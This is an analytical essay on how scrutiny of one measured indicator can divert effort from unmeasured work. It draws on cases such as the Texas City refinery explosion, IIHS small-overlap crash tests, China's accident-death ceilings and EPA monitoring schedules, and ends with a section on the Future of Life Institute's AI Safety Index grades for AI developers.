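English hospitals also had thresholds, but theirs were limits on waiting time. A patient left on the list gets closer to the limit every day, whereas a pupil far below a pass mark doesn't get closer to it by waiting. Hospital staff could therefore put off a patient with months to spare, but not indefinitely. The hospital targets also covered nearly all patients, while a Chicago school could avoid probation with 85% of its pupils below the national norm in reading.

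Which pupils lose out therefore depends on the pass mark and the share of pupils who must reach it. Lowering the pass mark gives weaker pupils a realistic chance of passing, but gives schools less reason to help those who already pass. Raising the required share makes it harder for schools to give up on the weakest pupils. But when 95% must pass, removing 20 failing pupils from the count brings a school as close to the target as teaching 19 of them to pass.

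## What happens when the figure under scrutiny is a safety figure?

Jacob could check Chicago's test scores against another exam because pupils took both. Safety is harder to check because the worst accidents are rare. An oil refinery may run for decades without a major explosion, so managers and regulators tend to judge its safety by more frequent events, such as worker injuries. The number of injuries can fall while the risk of an explosion grows.

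### The explosion at Texas City

BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, had a very low injury rate before 23 March 2005, when explosions and fires killed 15 people and injured 180. According to *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's investigation report, operators restarting a unit after maintenance pumped flammable liquid into a tower for more than three hours without letting any out. The level indicator showed the liquid falling while the tower was overfilling, and a separate high-level alarm failed. The liquid escaped through relief valves and shot out of a vent stack that had no flare to burn it safely. A vapour cloud formed and ignited. The people who died were contractors working in and around nearby trailers.

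This was a failure of process safety, which means keeping hazardous material and energy contained. Process safety depends on sound equipment, timely inspections, working alarms and trained operators. Personal safety concerns slips, falls, vehicle accidents and other events that usually hurt one worker at a time. Handrails and reminders can prevent many falls at a refinery, but they won't stop a corroded pipe from bursting.

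The distinction is central to the findings of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker Panel. BP set up the panel at the Chemical Safety Board's urging to examine safety management at its five American refineries. After more than 700 interviews, the panel found that BP had emphasised personal safety and significantly improved it, but had not emphasised process safety. BP had mainly used injury rates to measure process safety, a practice the panel said was not unique to BP. The falling rates gave the company "a false sense of confidence" that it was controlling the risk of a major accident.

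### What the injury rate left out

BP already had better information about the danger. In 2002 the director responsible for the site ordered a study of its condition, which the U.S. Chemical Safety Board later obtained. The study rated personal safety as excellent but warned of a possible major accident. The site had released hydrocarbons more than 80 times in 2000 and 2001, and many equipment inspections were overdue.

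The tower's records also showed warning signs. In more than three-quarters of its start-ups over the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the range the level instrument could read, and in nearly half it had stayed there for over an hour. Operators did not report these events, and managers did not look for them in the computer records.

By its official definition, the injury rate also excluded deaths, counting only recordable injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers. In 2003–04 it was the only safety measure in the refinery's bonus scheme, where safety counted for 10% and cost for 50%. Three people died in accidents at the refinery in 2004. Their deaths could not raise the rate, and BP managers increased the site's bonuses.

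BP would not have learned much from counting major accidents either. Suppose a well-run refinery has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a major explosion each year, and a badly run one has a 1 in 50 chance. The well-run refinery will get through ten years without an explosion 99% of the time, and the badly run one 82% of the time. Someone who initially thought a refinery was equally likely to be well or badly run should, after ten explosion-free years, put the chance that it is well run at only 55%. The Baker Panel warned that time without a process accident doesn't necessarily mean that all is well, and may breed complacency.

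Safety engineers therefore use leading indicators, which record whether protective work is getting done. Examples are the share of relief valves tested on time and the share of known defects repaired by their due date. They combine these with lagging indicators, such as counts of leaks and near misses, which record failures that have already happened. Both kinds give engineers information long before they could get it from an explosion.

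Texas City's process safety staff already tracked equipment inspections, relief valve tests and the completion of overdue safety work. But according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, BP left these measures out of the refinery's performance contract and its bonus scheme. At the end of 2004, the refinery had completed only 33% of the actions arising from its process safety investigations.

More measurement would not have been enough. The Baker Panel found that BP did not understand or accept what its existing process safety data indicated about the risk of a major accident. Senior managers had not forgotten the subject, since reports to a BP board committee discussed process safety between 1999 and 2005. But staff combined the refineries' results as they passed them up the company, so reports to the head of refining no longer showed problems at individual refineries. The Chemical Safety Board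 found that a 2004 report to the chief executive praised advances in safety without mentioning Texas City's three major accidents or three deaths that year.

The injury rate also misdirected the federal workplace safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates. *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*, in Oil & Gas Journal, reports that OSHA had carried out only one planned process safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998. After the explosion, OSHA inspectors found 301 violations that they classed as "egregious" and wilful.

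### Did work on injuries take effort away from process safety?

Process safety at Texas City declined while the company neglected it and rewarded performance on another figure. This resembles harmful displacement, except that most of the resources taken from process safety went into reducing costs rather than preventing injuries.

Maintenance spending at the Texas City refinery fell by 41% between 1992 and 1999, according to an internal review examined by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board. Amoco owned the refinery for most of that time, before merging with BP in 1999. BP's leaders then set a target of cutting costs by a further 25%, which the refinery nearly met. The central training staff shrank from 28 people to eight. The review concluded that the refinery's equipment problems were "clearly linked" to lower maintenance spending.

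Costs were also closely watched. BP and Texas City managers used industry comparisons from the consultancy Solomon Associates to set goals and allocate money. These compared refineries on measures including operating cost, staffing and reliability, but had no specific measure of process safety. They still gave some cause for concern, because Texas City ranked in the bottom quarter for reliability.

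There is some evidence that work on preventing injuries also took up staff time. In 2004 the refinery greatly expanded a programme in which staff watched one another work and pointed out unsafe behaviour. Nearly all BP employees at the site received training, and staff reported 48,000 observations that year. The programme did not typically cover process safety. The Baker Panel found that many initiatives from head office, though well intentioned, had overloaded refinery staff and may have undermined process safety. Neither investigation estimated how many hours of inspection or maintenance these programmes displaced.

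The two reports also differ on cause. The Chemical Safety Board blamed cost-cutting and failure to invest for leaving the refinery vulnerable, and listed BP's inadequate methods of measuring safety among the underlying causes. The Baker Panel was instructed not to duplicate the search for the causes of the explosion. It could not conclude whether BP had ever deliberately withheld safety funding to save money, but it found that the company had not always provided enough. These findings are compatible, since budget cuts can make a plant dangerous even if nobody intends them to.

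Accident investigators also know the outcome, which makes earlier warnings look clearer than they did at the time. The Baker Panel partly avoided this problem by examining four refineries that had not exploded as well as the one that had. It found significant weaknesses in process safety culture at all five, although some were far better than others. But the same company owned all five, relied on injury rates at every site, and put every site under pressure to save money, so comparing them can't show how much of the weakness came from relying on injury rates.

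BP could also have learned this before the explosion. In 2004, three of its process safety engineers, including the manager responsible for process safety at Texas City, published an article about accidents at BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland. They wrote that measures such as days away from work were a poor guide to process safety and that costs had received too much attention.

### Deepwater Horizon

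Five years later, on 20 April 2010, a blowout at BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig owned by the contractor Transocean. The presidential commission that investigated the blowout reported in 2011 that the rig had gone seven years without a lost-time accident, one that keeps an injured worker off the job. Managers from both companies were visiting the rig that day and had praised its record.

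The commission found that the crew and BP's supervisors had misread a pressure test that indicated the well was not sealed. It attributed the blowout largely to management failures. The Chemical Safety Board, which investigated this accident too, criticised both companies for concentrating on personal safety and paying too little attention to indicators of major hazards.

Seven years without a lost-time accident provides almost no information about whether a crew can interpret a pressure test. The record could easily have given visitors false confidence. But a rig can have a good injury record and a badly controlled well without one having caused the other. To show that effort was diverted, an inquiry would need evidence that work on preventing injuries had left less time or money for controlling the well.

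### A crash test on one side of the car

American crash tests offer a clearer case, because the testers later measured the side of the car they had ignored. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded non-profit, introduced its small-overlap test, in which the outer quarter of a car's front end hits a barrier at 40 mph, as if the corner had struck a tree or another vehicle. These crashes are hard to protect against because the impact misses most of the structure that normally absorbs a frontal collision.

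IIHS ran the test only on the driver's side, because a car on the road always has a driver but not always a passenger. According to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), 13 manufacturers then changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those earned the top rating of "good" afterwards.

In 2016 IIHS tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had all earned a good rating on the driver's side. The table gives the rating each passenger side would have received and compares intrusion, which is how far the structure was pushed into the cabin.

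| Model | Passenger-side rating | Passenger side compared with driver's side |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Similar intrusion |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Acceptable | Almost identical structure |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Acceptable | Slightly more intrusion |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Acceptable | Substantially more intrusion |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Marginal | 10 inches more intrusion |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Marginal | Substantially more intrusion |
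| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Poor | 13 inches more intrusion |

The RAV4's door opened in the crash, and a pillar that held the Rogue's door tore off completely. These were the only two models whose left and right structures looked different once engineers removed the bumper covers. The Forester and CX-5 looked symmetrical, but IIHS thought it likely that their makers had strengthened only the driver's side, perhaps with a different material or a few extra millimetres of metal.

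Some of the smaller gaps have innocent explanations. The supports for the steering wheel and pedals may strengthen the driver's footwell, and results vary somewhat between crashes. The Encore missed a good rating because the driver dummy's head slid between two airbags, not because the car's structure was weaker. Mueller and Nolan (2016) explain in *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses* that the ratings take account of restraints and dummy injuries as well as the car's structure.

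These results do not show that passengers became less safe after 2012. Showing this would require passenger-side tests of the same models before their redesign. If a manufacturer reinforced only the driver's side, the gap between the two sides grew while the passenger's protection stayed the same. The engineers did not extend their effort to the passenger's side, but there is no evidence that they reduced passengers' protection to improve the driver's.

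IIHS had also encouraged manufacturers to start with the driver's side if that meant they could improve more models quickly. This can be sensible. Suppose a company has ten models that sell equally well, and its engineers can strengthen either one side of all ten this year or both sides of five. If the front passenger seat is occupied on a quarter of journeys, the first plan protects ten drivers for every 6.25 people (five drivers and 1.25 passengers) protected by the second. This assumes that crashes are equally common on both sides and that each side protects only the person sitting there. The reasoning justifies a gap between the two sides only until the engineers have finished all the driver's sides.

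IIHS also ran its older moderate-overlap test, which uses 40% of the car's width, on the passenger side of the CR-V and the RAV4. Both did about as well as on the driver's side. Many models are sold worldwide, and countries that drive on the left run this test on the side where their drivers sit, so manufacturers had a reason to make both sides strong. They had no such reason with the small-overlap test, because only IIHS ran it. The comparison is only suggestive, because it covers two models and manufacturers had had many more years to adapt to the older test.

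IIHS began rating the passenger side of cars in 2017. According to Jalopnik's *The Toughest Car Crash Test Just Got Even Tougher*, cars from the 2018 model year needed an acceptable or good result to win the institute's highest award. None of the midsize cars in a group tested in 2017 had a passenger-side structure rated poor or marginal. The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017) reports that better airbags and belts had become the most urgent task.

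Small SUVs provide a closer comparison with the 2016 tests. FenderBender (2018) reports that five of seven earned a good passenger-side rating in April 2018, compared with one of seven in 2016. The two groups may have contained different models, and some manufacturers may have planned improvements before the new rating. Still, the quick improvement suggests that manufacturers could protect both sides at an acceptable cost. If so, the earlier gap was due more to what IIHS tested than to engineering limits.

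### China's ceilings on accidental deaths

Injury rates are a poor guide to the risk of explosions, and a driver-side crash test covers only part of the car. In 2004 China began to press officials on a figure much closer to the goal of safety, the number of people who die in accidents. Fisman and Wang (2017), in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, studied a programme that gave each province "death ceilings" for different categories of accident. Exceeding a ceiling hurt the promotion chances of officials in that province.

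Officials could stay below a ceiling by preventing deaths or by failing to report them. Fisman and Wang compared how often provinces reported totals just below and just above each ceiling. As with ambulance response times, these frequencies should change smoothly across the ceiling if the reports are honest. Instead, they found a sharp break at the ceiling in every category, which they interpreted as a sign of manipulation.

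Their inference depends on accidents being unpredictable. Suppose a province has a ceiling of 100 road deaths. Better policing might reduce the expected number from 105 to 95, but if each death is independent of the others, the actual total will often differ from that by ten or so. Safer roads would make totals above 100 less common, but they wouldn't let officials choose 99 over 101. If 20 provinces with this ceiling report between 96 and 100 deaths and only two report between 101 and 105, someone has probably been choosing the totals.

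A sharp break can also occur without falsification. Officials who see the count reach 98 in November might close dangerous mines or put more police on the roads until the year ends. English hospital staff produced a similar spike by treating patients just before the four-hour deadline, and many of those patients did leave sooner. A break in the totals is therefore strong evidence that officials responded to the ceiling, but weaker evidence that they falsified records. Independent counts from hospitals or burial records could help distinguish real reductions from falsified ones.

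To look for real improvement, Fisman and Wang compared provinces that gave city officials their own safety incentives with provinces that didn't. Accidental deaths fell more where city officials had incentives. This suggests that pressure at one level of government makes pressure at the other more effective, perhaps because a provincial governor can order safer mines but relies on local officials to inspect them.

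That comparison does not fully separate prevention from false reporting. City officials with promotions at stake have more reason both to prevent deaths and to leave them out of the count. Provinces that introduced these incentives may also have already cared more about safety. The comparison is more convincing if deaths fell well below the ceilings, because officials who were already far below them had less to gain from hiding more deaths.

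If a province hides four deaths to report 99 instead of 103, its total is wrong by about 4%, which is too little to explain a 30% fall in reported deaths. If the true total was 140, a report of 99 would conceal 41 deaths and could make a worsening record look like an improvement. The break shows where officials wanted their totals to be, but researchers need other evidence to estimate how many deaths officials concealed.

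### Moved effort, effort that did not spread, and false confidence

Three different failures can leave an organisation with a good safety figure but poor safety elsewhere. The bus company from the first example can illustrate all three. Suppose outside engineers would have found 5 brake defects per hundred buses if the newspaper had never printed the punctuality figures.

- **Moved effort.** As before, mechanics leave the depot for breakdown duty, and defects rise to 9.
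- **Effort that did not spread.** The manager hires extra mechanics for breakdowns and leaves the depot alone. Punctuality improves and defects stay at 5.
- **False confidence.** The council has cut the depot's budget for unrelated reasons. Without the newspaper, the manager would have noticed the problem and restored defects to 5. Instead, he assumes that punctual buses must be in good condition, and defects reach 9.

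Even if nobody works harder on an indicator, false confidence in it can do as much damage as moved effort, because it discourages people from correcting a problem that began elsewhere. A researcher who tracked only staff and money would find no link between the newspaper and the brakes. To find one, the researcher would have to look at what people believed and which warnings they ignored.

The evidence for false confidence at Texas City is strong. Maintenance spending had fallen for years because of cost targets, and executives believed safety was improving partly because injury figures were good. Some effort may also have moved from process safety to the behaviour programme, but nobody has measured how much. False confidence is also a plausible explanation for Deepwater Horizon, though the injury record does less to explain why the crew and supervisors misread the test.

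The crash test is mainly an example of effort that did not extend beyond what was tested. It could also have given buyers false confidence if they assumed that a good small-overlap rating covered the passenger seat. China's programme probably combined real prevention with gaming. If the central government believed every reported decrease, false records would also have given it false confidence.

The remedy depends on which failure has occurred. If effort has moved away from unwatched work, the remedy is to weaken the pressure on the indicator, or to give the unwatched work a budget and staff that managers cannot take away. Neither would have helped car passengers much. Weaker pressure on the driver's side might have made drivers less safe without making passengers any safer. Testing the passenger side addressed the gap directly, and the manufacturers' response suggests that they could afford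 the extra work.

BP's executives needed to stop treating the injury rate as a measure of explosion risk, just as users of AI systems need to know which dangers a safety test leaves out. Easing the pressure to reduce injuries would not have repaired Texas City's equipment, and more workers might have had falls. The Baker Panel recommended leading and lagging indicators for process safety, better audits, and an independent monitor who would report to BP's board annually for at least five years. An indicator of overdue inspections would have done little good unless someone understood it and could get the money for the inspections.

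Campbell's law applies to these new indicators too. If a refinery manager's bonus depends on completing inspections, staff may mark them complete without looking at the equipment. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found a similar practice at Texas City, where staff had marked critical steps in the start-up procedure as complete without carrying them out. Auditors can catch this by checking some of the equipment themselves instead of only counting completed forms.

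## Under what conditions does scrutiny of one indicator harm the whole?

English hospitals cut their waiting times without any clear rise in deaths, but pressure to earn a higher rating left the weakest pupils in some Texas schools worse off as adults. One way to compare such cases is the effort model, in which scrutiny lowers overall output when β*k* exceeds 1. Here *k* is how strongly watched and unwatched work compete, and β is the value of a unit of unwatched work relative to a unit of watched work.

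Seven conditions could make harm more likely. Three determine whether diverting effort does any harm: shared staff and a lack of spare capacity, which both raise *k*, and the importance of the unwatched work, which is β. The other four affect how large the loss becomes, how long it lasts, or whether outsiders notice it. They are failures that show up late or rarely, high stakes on one figure, weak commitment among staff to the unwatched work, and measurement that the organisation can predict.

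### Shared staff and spare capacity

If effort on an indicator displaces other work because both need the same people, the displacement should be worst where those people are scarcest. One test case is foreign aid for HIV programmes in sub-Saharan Africa, which grew rapidly in the 2000s. Grépin (2012) found that between 2003 and 2010 the aid crowded out childhood immunisation in some countries, especially those with the fewest health workers for their population. However, prenatal blood testing may have improved.

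A plausible explanation is that a nurse who treats HIV patients has less time to vaccinate children, whereas a clinic that can test blood for HIV can easily test it for other things. Donors paid for HIV work directly and did not publish a score, so this is evidence about competition for staff, not about publicity.

Sharing staff can also divert effort without causing overall harm. Doctors in English emergency departments put off some patients to treat others who were nearing the four-hour deadline, yet deaths fell overall. Harm can also have causes other than competition for staff. Process safety at BP's Texas City refinery declined mainly because of cost cuts, and work on preventing injuries probably took few staff away from it.

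Spare capacity should protect work that isn't scrutinised, because people with spare time can take on more without dropping anything. Grépin's finding about scarce health workers supports this. So does evidence from English hospitals, which met their waiting-time targets without neglecting emergency patients while their budgets were growing, though the extra money could have helped in ways other than creating spare capacity.

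### The value of the neglected work, and when its failure shows

In the model, *k* is always below 1, so β*k* can exceed 1 only if β does. Scrutiny therefore lowers output only if a unit of unwatched work matters more than a unit of watched work. Weaker competition lowers *k*, so the unwatched work has to matter even more. Halving *k* from 0.5 to 0.25, for example, raises the break-even value of β from 2 to 4.

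The English eye clinic, where patients lost their sight, fits this claim. The four-hour target fits it as the opposite case, because the watched work was itself a matter of life and death. But these are only two cases, and researchers can't randomly assign how important a task is. People also disagree about β, so the claim can be proved wrong only if someone commits to a value before seeing the results.

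The model doesn't include time, so it doesn't cover what happens when neglect takes years to become visible. It does give the loss in each period, which is *s*(β*k* − 1)/(1 − *k*²), or about 0.33 units with the earlier values (*k* = 0.5, β = 3 and *s* = 0.5). If a period is a year and the manager notices and reverses the damage after one year, the organisation loses only that amount. If it takes ten years, the organisation loses about 3.3 units, which is more than a full year's output.

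Evidence from British family doctors supports the claim that slow feedback lets harm build up. Under a scheme that paid them for some kinds of care, the care that earned no payments showed no overall change in the first year but later fell below its earlier trend. In English emergency departments, return visits gave staff quick feedback, and they may have corrected themselves.

Slow feedback does not cause neglect by itself. Weak protection on the passenger side of a car also shows up only in rare crashes, but there is no evidence that manufacturers weakened that side when the insurers' institute tested the driver's side.

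### High stakes on one figure

In the model, raising the stakes, *s*, increases whatever harm or benefit comes from diverting effort, at least until no unwatched work is left, so high stakes alone should not turn a benefit into a harm. Researchers can test this by comparing organisations that face more and less pressure from the same policy.

Two comparisons of this kind found no harm from greater pressure. English hospitals with more patients close to the waiting limit did not have higher death rates, and American schools at greater risk of failing did not do worse in science. Harm can also occur without high stakes. The American nursing home website came with no fines or bonuses, but one study still found that unreported aspects of care got worse.

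The evidence against concentrating the stakes on a pass mark is stronger. In Chicago, the gains went to pupils near the pass mark and not to the weakest, and the losses in Texas also fell on the lowest-scoring pupils. In the model's terms, a pass mark makes *s* high for people near it and close to zero for the rest.

Broad scrutiny may have the opposite effect from scrutiny of one indicator, since heavy polluters disclosed less selectively than other companies, particularly in countries where they were more exposed to such scrutiny.

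### Staff who care about the unwatched work

The worked example gave the organisation the same concern, *w*, for both tasks. If it has a separate level of concern for unwatched work, *w*₂, the solution for unwatched effort becomes

*e*₂ = (*w*₂ − *k*(*w* + *s*))/(1 − *k*²)

As before, more commitment raises the starting level of unwatched work but doesn't change how much of it each unit of scrutiny removes. With *w* = 1 and *k* = 0.5, raising *w*₂ from 1 to 1.5 doubles the scrutiny needed to eliminate the unwatched work, from 1 to 2. Commitment would slow the decline only if it worked as a fixed limit, as when an engineer refuses to let a bus leave the depot with unchecked brakes.

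The evidence on commitment is thin and comes from individual cases. English hospital staff widely agreed that long waits were a problem, which may have helped the targets succeed, but they were committed to the work under scrutiny. At the eye clinic, incident forms recorded the harm but did not prevent it. BP's process safety engineers published their doubts about injury measures before the explosion. People who care about neglected work may be unable to protect it if someone else controls the appointments or the budget.

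### Measurement that the organisation can predict

An organisation that knows when outsiders will measure it can perform well at those times and make less effort at others. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) tested this with American air quality.

Under the Clean Air Act, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decides whether counties meet national limits on particulate matter, small airborne particles that can harm the heart. A county that exceeds the limits faces stricter rules for its factories and can eventually lose federal approval for highway projects. Most monitors drew air through filters that staff had to collect and analyse, so to save money many sites took readings only every sixth day, on dates the EPA published in advance.

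Zou measured pollution on the other five days using data from a NASA satellite, which passed over each area at about 10:30 every morning and recorded how much sunlight the particles in the air blocked. Zou analysed 1,193 sites using data from 2001 to 2013. On average, the air contained 1.6% more particles on unmonitored days than on monitored ones, a difference similar to that between weekdays and weekends. Pollution was roughly level across the five unmonitored days and dropped sharply on the monitored day.

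Weather and working weeks don't follow a six-day cycle, so the calendar itself is the most likely cause. Three further checks support this:

- Sites that took readings every day had no such gap.
- Monitors for other hazardous pollutants mostly followed the same calendar, but no legal limit applied to their readings, and they had no gap either.
- When 490 of the six-day sites closed, the gap around them disappeared.

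After monitors closed, pollution rose on the days they would have been running and hardly changed on other days, compared with similar sites where monitors stayed open. Polluters had therefore been cutting emissions on monitored days, not simply moving them to the rest of the week. The harm came from misleading readings rather than displaced pollution, since the air was no worse than it would have been without the monitors. Those readings could spare a county the stricter rules it needed.

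The gap was largest when a misleading reading mattered most. It exceeded 7% when a county's fine-particle level in the previous month had been above 15 micrograms per cubic metre, the annual limit at the time. When pollution was far below the limit, there was no detectable gap. If pollution at ground level is 7% higher on all five unmonitored days, the true average is about 5.8% above the monitor's reading. A county with a true average of 15.5 would then report about 14.6 and meet the limit.

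Local governments probably helped produce the gap. They follow the readings closely and bear some of the penalties, whereas factories rarely have ready access to the previous month's results. Many local agencies issue public warnings on polluted days, asking people to drive less and save energy. Zou examined 6,232 of these warnings and found that agencies were about 10% more likely to issue one on a monitored day. The monitoring schedule affected only about 100 warnings, so warnings alone can't explain the gap.

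Large gaps were also more common in counties with many wood-product manufacturers, whose plants ran at roughly 60% of capacity. Zou suggests that this spare capacity let them move production away from monitored days, which a coal plant running around the clock can't easily do. Spare capacity can therefore make gaming easier, even though it can also protect unwatched work.

Zou found no significant gap at sites that took readings every third day, which suggested that more frequent monitoring could solve much of the problem. But the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) later found that fine-particle pollution was about 9% higher when some sites on that schedule were offline, and about 4% higher when some daily sites were offline. Part of this may be innocent, since a wildfire can raise pollution and disable a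 monitor on the same day. The inspectors did not accuse any site of malicious behaviour.

But the gap could change official decisions. Among the sites where air was worse when the monitor was offline, 18% would have gone from meeting the standard to failing it if the calculation had accounted for the gap. The EPA agreed to restrict circulation of the calendar and to check monitors regularly against other measurements of pollution.

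Keeping the monitoring schedule secret would not stop an agency from switching off its own monitor on a high-pollution day. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What’s Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 monitors for strategic shutdowns and found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas. In an interview with Resources, Zou described one remedy, used by the Acid Rain Program, which covers sulphur dioxide from power plants. If too many readings are missing, the program replaces them with the highest recent value, so a plant that skips a high reading may be assigned an even higher one.

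### Hiding how much each indicator counts

Outsiders can also make measurement less predictable by hiding which indicators will count most. Bevan and Hood proposed making the assessment of English hospitals more random, by analogy with exams, where students who don't know the questions have to study the whole syllabus.

*Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) models when this works. It extends Holmstrom and Milgrom's model by assuming that only the agent knows which of his two tasks is harder for him. An equal amount of the harder task takes him λ times as much effort. The principal can measure both tasks and needs both done.

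If the principal openly pays the same rate for each task, the agent does only the easier one. To make him willing to do both, the principal would have to pay λ times as much for the harder task. But an agent who finds that task easy would like this contract even more, so he would choose it and do only that task. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of open contracts of this simple kind can get both types of agent to do both tasks.

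Now suppose that the principal tosses a coin after the agent has done the work. The task that wins earns the agent *b* per unit, and the other earns nothing. An agent who has neglected one task risks losing most of his pay, so he can protect himself by doing some of each. The amount by which his effort on the easier task exceeds his effort on the harder one is

gap = ln λ / (*r* × *b*)

where *r* measures how much he dislikes risk. If λ is 1.2 and *b* is 1, an agent with *r* = 4 puts about 55% of his effort into the easier task. An agent with *r* = 1 puts in 71%, and one with *r* = 0.5 puts in 91%. If *r* is below about 0.4, the agent ignores the harder task completely, and the coin toss achieves nothing.

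Hiding the weights exposes the agent to more risk in two ways, and the principal has to pay him more to accept it. His pay now depends on a coin toss. It also depends on a single measure, so errors in the two measures no longer partly cancel out. When the errors are independent and λ is close to 1, the risk from measurement error costs roughly twice as much as it would if the principal paid equally for both tasks and got the same total effort. The principal can reduce this cost by paying something for the task that loses the toss, but the agent then has less reason to balance his effort.

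Ederer and colleagues find that hidden weights are more likely to be worth these costs in four circumstances:

1. The agent only slightly prefers one task to the other, so balancing them costs him little.
2. The agent strongly dislikes risk.
3. The principal needs both tasks, and more of one can't easily make up for less of the other.
4. The measures are accurate, or their errors tend to go in the same direction, so using both would not have cancelled out much error anyway.

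An open scheme is better if the principal already knows which task the agent finds harder, because she can pay more for it. It is also better if the agent is not risk-averse enough to balance his effort across tasks, or if the principal has little need for that balance.

This is a theoretical result, and applying it to organisations requires some guesswork about how they regard risk. A hospital manager who could lose his job over one bad result may behave like the cautious agent, while a large company with many products may not. Hiding the weights also works only if someone can measure both tasks. A newspaper could toss a coin each month to decide whether to publish punctuality figures or brake defects, but only if an engineer could inspect the brakes. It would need just one measurement a month. Ederer and colleagues note that uncertainty about which task will count is especially useful when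 the principal can afford to measure only one.

### When scrutiny improves the whole

Scrutiny can raise overall performance if the two kinds of work are complements, so that *k* is negative. Prenatal blood testing and unreported care in high-scoring American nursing homes may be examples.

Scrutiny can also help an organisation that was slack, meaning it had idle time or used poor methods. Suppose each of the bus company's twenty mechanics has one idle hour a day. If the headlines create 20 hours of extra breakdown work a day, the mechanics can do it all in their idle time, and the depot loses nothing. If they create 30 hours, ten have to come from inspections. A study done while the mechanics still had idle time would find a benefit that more pressure might not repeat. The benefit from complements, by contrast, should continue as pressure grows.

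Some results fit this account. Texas schools trying to escape the lowest rating raised their pupils' later earnings, perhaps because those schools had the most room to improve. English hospitals with shorter waits may have become more efficient, but their higher readmissions could mean that some had used up spare beds they needed. Outsiders may mistake unused time or space for waste if they don't see the bad weeks when it is needed.

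### The evidence for each condition

The causal evidence is strongest for predictable measurement and pass marks. Studies that compare organisations or follow trends also show that effort moves between tasks that share staff, but they show less clearly whether overall performance suffers. Claims about staff commitment and the importance of unwatched work rest mainly on case studies.

The conditions often occur together, but the number present doesn't predict whether scrutiny will harm the whole. English hospitals faced high stakes, published targets and competition for the same staff, yet researchers found no clear overall loss in the outcomes they measured.

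| Condition | What to look for | Direction of the evidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of work need the same people | Staff whom managers can move from one to the other | Supports diversion, mixed on overall harm | Causal studies of diversion, correlations and cases |
| Unwatched work matters more than watched work | A value of β that someone states before seeing the results | Supportive, but depends on values | Model and cases |
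| Failure shows late or rarely | Overdue inspections, backlogs and outcomes several years later | Suggests that harm lasts longer, not that it starts | One trend study and cases |
| High stakes rest on one figure or pass mark | Jobs or money tied to the figure, and gains only near the mark | Mixed for high stakes, supportive for pass marks | Causal studies |
| There is no spare capacity | Full wards, unfilled posts and regular overtime | Supportive for displacement, but spare capacity can help gaming | Mainly correlations |
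| Staff have weak commitment to unwatched work | Whether staff can refuse to give up time or money for it | Unclear | Cases |
| The organisation can predict measurement | Performance when the usual measurement is not running | Strong for misleading figures, weak for a worse total | Causal study of air pollution, and theory on hidden weights |

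## Have AI developers moved resources toward the safety matters under scrutiny?

Outsiders judge AI developers on several things rather than on one shared measure, such as a waiting list or an exam result. They look at the test results that companies publish with new models, at accidents and misuse reported in the news, and at safety frameworks, in which a company sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Several outside groups also grade the companies. Much of this scrutiny concerns documents and procedures, because outsiders can read a policy more easily than they can check whether a model is safe.

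A developer would be diverting effort within safety if it moved people, money or computing power to these visible matters from safety work that few outsiders follow. If the people came from product teams instead, the developer would be doing more safety work overall. There is a good deal of public evidence about what has changed in the visible work, but very little about where the effort came from.

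### How the AI Safety Index grades companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, publishes a widely reported set of grades. The summary of its *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) describes the aim as "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards".

The latest edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), rates nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents, news reports and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew well, using fixed standards instead of ranking the companies against one another. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged them within each domain. The overall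 score is the average of the six domain scores.

The reviewers decide for themselves how much each indicator counts, and the Future of Life Institute keeps their individual grades confidential. A company that wants a better grade therefore can't be sure which indicators to work on, as in Ederer and colleagues' model of hidden weights. But the institute also publishes a list of changes each company could make to raise its score "with relatively modest effort", which gives companies specific targets.

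The index doesn't capture some important work. The institute can't assess how much companies invest in protecting their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) because companies rarely disclose it. It also warns that the index may undervalue safety culture, which is hard to measure. A developer could move effort away from either without lowering its score.

### Have the grades improved?

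The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) was the first edition and covered six companies. The table shows results for five of them across all four editions, using the 2024 grades reported by United Nations University and the institute's later scores, including those in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025).

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
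|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| xAI | D- | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |

All five companies scored higher in the second edition than in the first. After that, Anthropic's score hardly changed, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's rose a little and then levelled off, Meta's rose, and xAI's fell. If reputational pressure works, these figures suggest that it either worked quickly and then stopped, or affects some companies much more than others.

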